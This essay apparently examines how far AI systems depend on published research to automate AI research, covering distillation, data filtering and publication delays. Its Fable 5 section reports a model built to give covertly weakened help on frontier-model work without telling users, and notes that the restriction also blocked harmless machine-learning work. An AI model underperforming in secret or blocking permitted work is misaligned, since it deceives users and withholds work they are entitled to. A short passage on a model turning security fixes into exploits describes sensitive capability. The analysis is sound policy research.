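| Route | What happened | What the follower now knows |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Its staff read another group's paper on the rule | The rule, as described in the paper |
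| Independent discovery | Its own researchers tried many ways of choosing text | The rule, and what else they tried |
| Staff moves | It hired an engineer who had worked on the leader's model | The rule, and probably how to make it work |
| Training on a rival's outputs | It trained its model on answers from the leader's model | Some of the leader's skills in model form, but not the rule |

The lag is four months in every case, but the importance of publication depends on how followers catch up. If they rely on published methods, the literature contains most of what a skilled team needs to get close to the frontier. If they make the same discoveries independently, they may not need a particular paper. If they depend on hiring, tacit knowledge still matters. If they train on a rival's outputs, they need access to a better model as well as the literature.

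There is some evidence for each route. Muon was first described in a blog post, and several Chinese companies have since used it in their large models, so published methods clearly help. But DeepMind's embargo on papers lasts six months, while the average lag Epoch found is four months. If the embargo starts when a model is released, a follower that matches the model in four months can't have relied on the paper. The embargo might start well before the release, though, since a company can write up a method long before it sells a model that uses it.

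OpenAI's reasoning model o1 shows why it is hard to tell whether a discovery was independent. OpenAI released a preview in September 2024 but didn't publish the training method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost according to Epoch AI, and published its weights and a paper on how it was made. DeepSeek's researchers didn't have a paper from OpenAI to work from, but they could build on years of published work on reinforcement learning, and o1's release had shown that training a model to reason at length before answering was worth the effort.

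Companies also recruit each other's researchers, partly to learn how a competitor achieved something. Hiring is slower and more expensive than reading a paper, but a new employee can answer questions and recognise problems that nobody has written down. Outsiders rarely learn which methods a new employee brought, so this way of catching up is the hardest to measure.

In distillation, a follower sends another developer's model a huge number of prompts and trains its own model on the answers. Fast Company Middle East reports Google's allegation that somebody prompted its Gemini model more than 100,000 times to work out what makes it so capable. A follower that relied only on distillation would have trouble overtaking the leader, since it would be learning from a model that already exists. Its compute figures would also make it look more efficient than it was, because they leave out the compute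 the leader used for the original model.

Followers probably combine all of these. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, argues that the gap moves in cycles. A leading company makes an advance and pulls ahead, then others identify the main ideas, reverse-engineer and reproduce them, and close the gap, with distillation speeding this up. If that is right, the average lag also depends on when it is measured. Five months of data from near the start of a cycle would show a longer lag than five months from near the end, even if followers copied equally fast in both.

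The lag includes delays unrelated to learning how a method works. A follower may understand a method in a week but wait three months for chips, and either company may finish a model long before releasing it. To separate the routes, researchers would need to track individual methods rather than whole models, recording when the leader first used each one, when a description became public and when the follower adopted it. DeepMind's embargoed papers would make a good test. If rivals often adopted the methods before the embargo ended, publication could not be the explanation. The companies would have to give researchers access to their records.

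Even if published methods explained the whole lag, an AI system might not be able to use them to do what Moonshot and DeepSeek did. Both companies have skilled researchers, their own training code and experience with large runs. Their success is evidence that published work can be enough for teams with those advantages.

AI systems may help followers catch up faster by working out private knowledge from public information. In an October 2026 test, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but hadn't yet reached users. The model used the fixes to produce working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. However, a newly released language model reveals much less about its training than a fix reveals about a flaw, because a fix shows exactly which lines of code were wrong.

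### How companies use AI in their own research

The companies with the most private knowledge also have the best research agents, and they have begun to report how much they use them. OpenAI reported on its own researchers in *Research acceleration* in September 2026. A chart that Willison reproduces shows the daily value of the median researcher's coding-agent use, which rose from close to zero in February to about $50 by April, about $150 by June and roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the steep rise from late July began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. In October, Epoch AI's Luke Emberson and Yafah Edelman estimated that this use, valued at OpenAI's customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month.

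Spending measures how much researchers use agents, not what they get from them. An agent also costs money when it reruns almost identical experiments, as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did in InnovationEval. On the other hand, Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year, so $600 in August probably bought more work than $600 would have in February. The figures are good evidence that OpenAI's researchers find agents useful, but they don't show how much faster the research is going.

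### Moving Claude to AMD's chips

Anthropic gave investors a more concrete example. Most AI companies write their software in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system for its own chips. To use another maker's chips, engineers have to rewrite and optimize the kernels, the small routines that carry out a model's calculations on the chip. Anthropic already ran Claude on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and Brown said that adding a new kind used to take dozens of engineers months of work. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) gives the earlier time as up to 12 months. For AMD's chips, Anthropic gave the task to its Mythos model. Claude was running on them in three days, and Mythos had written or adapted almost all of the kernels.

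The three-day result covered only prompt processing, the stage in which a model reads its input before answering, and only for one Anthropic model, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Its AI Model Cut AMD Chip Switch to Three Days* (2026). Claude reached a useful speed at that stage, but Anthropic had not moved all of Claude's training and everyday operation to AMD. Comparing three days with up to 12 months therefore overstates the gain if the earlier projects covered more.

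*一周末打通AMD全套适配*, a July article by Li Dan on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how the same work was done. One engineer gave Claude the task and left it running over a weekend on a single rack of machines that AMD had supplied. By Monday the engineer had a graph showing that performance had climbed throughout the weekend. Brown said the team had expected a big project.

Even for one stage of one model, this is a lot of skilled engineering for an agent to do almost alone. But agents do best at this kind of task. Anthropic had working kernels for other chips, so Claude could adapt existing code and compare its results with theirs. Speed is easy to measure, so Claude could tell whether each change had helped. In both ways, the task was more like replicating a paper with access to its code than answering an open research question.

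### Why success inside a company doesn't show that papers are enough

Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents can use the company's training code, internal tools and records of earlier experiments, including failed ones, as well as the public record. They also work alongside people who know which problems are worth solving and can answer questions quickly. In the invented skipping project, such an agent would have the script for spotting junk, the cleaning recipe and the eleven losing thresholds, none of which the two researchers published.

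So the companies' reports are strong evidence that automation is advancing, but they can't show how much of it depends on private knowledge. With only public code and AMD's documentation, Claude might have completed the AMD task just as quickly, or it might have spent weeks rediscovering tricks that Anthropic's engineers had already built into their other kernels.

A comparison could show how much a company's private material helps agents with a particular task. One group of agents would get the company's code, notes and access to its staff. Another group, running on the same model with the same chips, would get only papers and public code. If both groups did equally well, the private material would have added little to that task. Kernels would be a good place to start, because anyone can download an open-weight model such as Kimi K2.6 and measure how fast it runs on AMD's chips.

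Only the companies could run the half of the experiment that uses private material. Outsiders could run the other half, but the same model might help them less, because Anthropic has at times limited how much its models help outsiders build frontier systems.

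## What happens when knowledge is kept from models

If AI systems need published research to do AI research, a model trained without any should be noticeably worse at it. Developers could test this with data filtering, which removes chosen subjects from the training data so that a model does not learn them. The two closest experiments removed biology and medicine, not AI research, so they can only suggest what removing AI research would do.

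### Taking biology out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to create open-weight models that could not help anyone make a biological weapon. Developers can train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads the weights can usually undo this with a few hundred steps of further training. The team instead tried to prevent its models from learning the relevant material in the first place.

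The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. To filter the training text, they had a language model list telltale terms from 24,453 documents on risky areas of biology, then used a program to search the text for those terms. About 92% of the training documents had too few of the terms to be flagged. The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents. A gentler one sent flagged documents from the last stage of training to a classifier, a small program that sorts text into categories, and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much compute as training.

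The team then asked the models questions on subjects such as modifying viruses. A model can score well on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original version of this test, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. It also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than guessing on that version. The team found no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

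The filtered models also resisted further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing biology, lasting more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. But they could still find and use information on this unfamiliar subject when it was in the prompt. The team made 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. This was an easy test of that ability, because every answer was in the abstract.

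### What 7,000 times less compute means

Dropping whole documents discards a lot of harmless text. A news report about a war, for example, may have only one paragraph on a disease. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They chose medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because the models they could train, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring. A classifier marked the medical tokens. In the most effective version, the training program blanked out these tokens and did not train the model to predict them.

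Rathi and Radford expressed the effect as a loss of compute. They trained ordinary models of several sizes and recorded how well each one predicted medical articles. Larger training runs gave smaller errors, which produced a curve. They then measured a filtered model's error on the same articles and looked up how much compute an ordinary model would need to do equally badly:

slowdown = compute used on the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same error

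For the largest model, the slowdown was more than 7,000. Dropping whole documents gave a slowdown of only about 30.

Error falls slowly as compute rises, so a moderate increase in error corresponds to a large loss of compute. The figure of 7,000 therefore doesn't mean that the model knew a 7,000th as much medicine. If every tenfold increase in compute cut the error by 10%, for example, a slowdown of 7,000 would mean an error about 50% higher, and a slowdown of 30 would mean one about 17% higher.

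The filtered models still scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Scores in biology fell slightly, while those in other sciences and the humanities stayed about the same. The slowdown also grew with model size, so it might be greater in a frontier model.

### Would the same filter work on AI research?

AI research would be harder to isolate than virology, which has words that rarely occur elsewhere. Machine learning papers consist largely of linear algebra, probability and code, which a developer would want to keep. If removing medicine slightly damaged a model's knowledge of biology, removing machine learning could damage its knowledge of programming and mathematics. A narrower filter would spare those subjects but leave the model most of what it needs to work out the missing ideas.

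A filter could remove the paper on the invented skipping rule and every discussion of it, for example, but the model would still read that students learn faster when they skip flashcards they already know, and it could write the rule in a few lines of ordinary code. The exact calculation behind the Muon optimizer would be easier to keep from a model. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the training text, but not for general tendencies such as writing toxic text. By that reasoning, a filter could keep a model from learning Muon's formula but not the habit of changing one thing at a time.

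A filter could also miss fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from short phrases in English documents. Much AI research appears in similar fragments, such as code comments and forum arguments.

Even a perfect training-data filter wouldn't affect what an agent reads while it works, so the developer would have to restrict its searches as well. But reading might not make up for everything lost in training. Having the SDPO paper wasn't enough for Claude Fable 5 in InnovationEval, and a model that had never learned what an optimizer was would presumably do worse.

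Users of an open-weight model could also train it on the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues think anyone who tries this with dangerous biology may be held back by a shortage of good text, which experts would have to assemble. But AI papers are free, and Olmo 3's pretraining used about 50 billion tokens of arXiv papers from all fields, counting repeats. That is well over a hundred times as much text as O'Brien's team used when it tried to restore a model's knowledge of biology.

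A direct test would compare two models that differ only in whether their training data includes machine learning papers, code and discussion. Both would attempt the same research problem, first without a library of AI papers and then with one.

| How the filtered model does | What that would suggest |
|---|---|
| As well as the other model, even without the library | Published AI research isn't necessary for this problem |
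| Worse without the library, equally well with it | Published AI research is necessary, but a model can look it up |
| Worse even with the library | Training on the literature builds skills that reading it later doesn't |

Testing whether filtering AI research papers out of the training data makes a model worse at AI research would be expensive. A model like O'Brien's is too weak to do AI research even with the papers, so it has no such ability for filtering to remove. The test would need a model close to the frontier, and the companies that can train one have little commercial reason to make it bad at AI research.

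### Anthropic's limits on Claude Fable 5

A developer can also leave the knowledge in a model and restrict who gets to use it. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), lists safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. If a request triggered a safeguard, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user got a notice.

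Anthropic disclosed another limit only in the 319-page system card, the document in which it reports on a model's safety. Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker help with requests about building frontier language models, without telling the user. Willison reproduces the original wording, which mentions methods such as changing the user's prompt or adjusting the model itself. Its examples of restricted work are pretraining pipelines, software for training across many chips and the design of AI chips. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

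The revised version, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), gives the company's reasons. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this danger was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers most willing to break them would have gained the most.

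In the same document, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers. It also had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. So Anthropic restricted the model well before full automation, because of what partial automation might do for a rival.

Critics objected most strongly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could not trust the model in his own profession. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared that researchers using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part of their work (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

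The day after the release, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limit visible. According to the company's explanation in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, a visible safeguard takes time to develop because people can probe it for weaknesses, so it has to be robust. A hidden one could target fewer requests and let the company release the model sooner.

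Anthropic stopped keeping the restriction secret but left it in place. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the restriction now covers Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and blocked requests go to Opus 5. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, warns that harmless machine learning work can also trigger the restriction.

The 0.03% figure estimates the share of requests the limit would affect, not how much it would slow a rival. A blocked user loses only the difference between Fable and Opus, and Opus 5 was weaker but still useful in Prime Intellect's offline speedrun. A rival can also use another company's model. The restricted tasks are mostly large-scale engineering, where papers leave out a lot, so the episode is weak evidence about the value of published ideas.

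Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic was letting itself use the best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated. He suggested instead that the company with the best model be barred from using it to work on frontier AI, while everyone else is allowed to. Howard doesn't want to slow AI down, but he said a company that wants to should restrict itself first.

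Howard claims that under his rule the frontier wouldn't advance "by definition" (Fortune, 2026), but a follower could use the leader's model to overtake the leader, which would advance the frontier. His objection about power doesn't depend on this claim, and Anthropic's plan to have Claude discover compute multipliers strengthens that objection. The best reply is that a careful leader needs a lead to have time for safety work, which is close to Bostrom's concern about openness. That reply works only if the leader would slow down when safety required it.

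### Releasing research later or in part

Anthropic was restricting a finished model. Researchers can also restrict what they publish. The Partnership on AI, which brings together companies and other organisations interested in AI, issued six recommendations on responsible publication for researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. Its guidance describes several ways to publish without releasing everything at once:

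- **Delayed release**, in which researchers wait until they are satisfied with the protections against harm.
- **Staged release**, in which they publish weaker versions first and watch how people use them.
- **Evented release**, in which they wait for a particular event, such as another group getting close to publishing the same thing.
- **Timed release**, in which they announce a date in advance.

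Researchers can also share sensitive parts only with people they trust, or leave those parts out. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the biology text they had filtered out.

The best-known staged release is GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper on the model and released a small version, but held back the full 1.5-billion-parameter version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news or spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students at Brown University had trained and released their own copy.

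OpenAI gained about six months before the copy appeared. It had withheld the model's weights, training code and data, but its paper had described the ideas from the start. This kind of staged release limits who can use the current model but does little to stop others from building the next one.

In computer security, someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker first, so the maker can fix it before attackers learn of it. The Partnership on AI points out that in AI it is often unclear whom to tell. If the skipping rule made it easier to automate research, nobody could issue a fix while publication was delayed. The delay would help only if people used the time for something else, such as improving how they monitor research agents.

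### How much delay one secret idea buys

Suppose the company that employs the two researchers keeps the skipping rule secret. Other groups will get it when one of them discovers and publishes it, or when it leaks. Let *n* be the number of other groups working on the problem, *T* the average number of months one group would need to find the rule alone, and *L* the average number of months until a leak. If discoveries and leaks are independent, and each is equally likely in any month until it happens, then:

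average wait = 1 / (*n*/*T* + 1/*L*)

In a hypothetical case with invented inputs, ten groups would each need five years to rediscover a withheld result, and a leak would take two years on average. The average wait for whichever comes first is 1 / (10/60 + 1/24), or 4.8 months. That is shorter than DeepMind's six-month embargo and close to the average four-month lag of open-weight models.

If the other groups also keep their discoveries secret, each has to find the rule itself or wait for the leak. In effect *n* falls to 1, and the average wait rises to about 17 months. So one company's secrecy achieves little if the rest of the field keeps publishing. Research agents would shorten the wait in both cases. The table shows what happens if they cut the time each group needs from five years to one.

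| Time one group needs alone | Average wait if others publish | Average wait if nobody publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | 4.8 months | 17 months |
| One year | 1.1 months | 8 months |

The waits in the last column are probably too long, because a secret that several groups know is more likely to leak.

Waiting for an idea delays automation by less than the length of the wait. The skipping rule has a compute multiplier of 1.25. If the other groups' effective compute triples every year anyway, that growth alone yields a 1.25-fold increase in about 2.4 months. Without the rule, these groups are about 2.4 months behind where they would be with it, and they recover most of that time once they get the rule.

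Suppose these groups would automate some part of their research a year from now if they had the rule. If others publish and each group needs five years, the chance that the rule is still secret in a year is e^(−12/4.8), or about 8%. Withholding it then delays the groups by about six days on average (8% of 2.4 months). If nobody publishes, a given group has about a 50% chance of still lacking the rule after a year, and the average delay is a little over a month.

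Withholding a bigger idea could matter far more. At the same growth rate, making up for the 352-fold saving that Gundlach and colleagues projected for the transformer would take more than five years. But the saving was much smaller in small models, so the transformer's inventors would have had trouble knowing in 2017 that theirs was the paper to withhold.

The calculation covers only the groups that lack the rule. The company that invented the rule can use it immediately. If that company is also the closest to automating AI research, keeping the rule secret doesn't delay automation, and makes it more likely that this company automates AI research first.

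### Restricting research by agreement

An agreement among governments could bind the leading companies too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt progress towards superhuman AI, published a draft agreement in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban research that brings superhuman AI closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

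The draft restricts research as well as chips because better algorithms weaken a limit on compute. Each new compute multiplier would let developers train a better model within the limit, so governments would have to keep lowering it or slow the discovery of multipliers.

Bans on research are harder to enforce than limits on large training runs. A frontier run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors can look for. But eight H100s were enough for about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue. To enforce a research ban, inspectors would have to monitor small groups with ordinary equipment, and research agents would let each group test more ideas.

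The Partnership on AI looks at how other fields have handled dangerous knowledge. American law treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody creates it, though critics have questioned whether this is constitutional. Biologists have relied more on the judgement of journals, with mixed results. In 2018 a journal published a method for making horsepox despite warnings that it could help someone recreate smallpox. Neither precedent fits AI research well, because the field has far more everyday uses than bomb design and researchers have already published most of its basic methods.

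### What secrecy costs

Without open publication, mistakes are harder to find. The Partnership on AI warns that researchers who don't publish get less feedback and may fall into groupthink. In the Fable 5 episode, users could protest the hidden limit because Anthropic had described it in the system card. They couldn't easily have detected it themselves. A company that disclosed less would have avoided the criticism and might have kept the policy.

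Secrecy also slows safety research, which depends on the same papers. Rathi and Radford built on the document filters of O'Brien's team and others, and released their own code. A policy could exempt safety papers, but somebody would have to decide which papers count as safety research. A classifier that finds medical tokens to remove could, with different training, find the most useful tokens to keep, which would help developers train better models with less compute, much like the skipping rule.

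Companies may also use safety as an excuse to protect their business, which the Partnership on AI lists as one way a publication policy can go wrong. Several critics accused Anthropic of this. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* interprets the policy as a response to rivals, especially in China. Safety and business motives can both be real, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each matters.

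University groups would lose more than frontier companies. A frontier company that can't read a rival's paper has the chips and staff to rediscover many of the results. A university group with eight chips can't repeat a large test, so it would have to do without the result, even if it wanted the result only to check whether the rival's model was safe.
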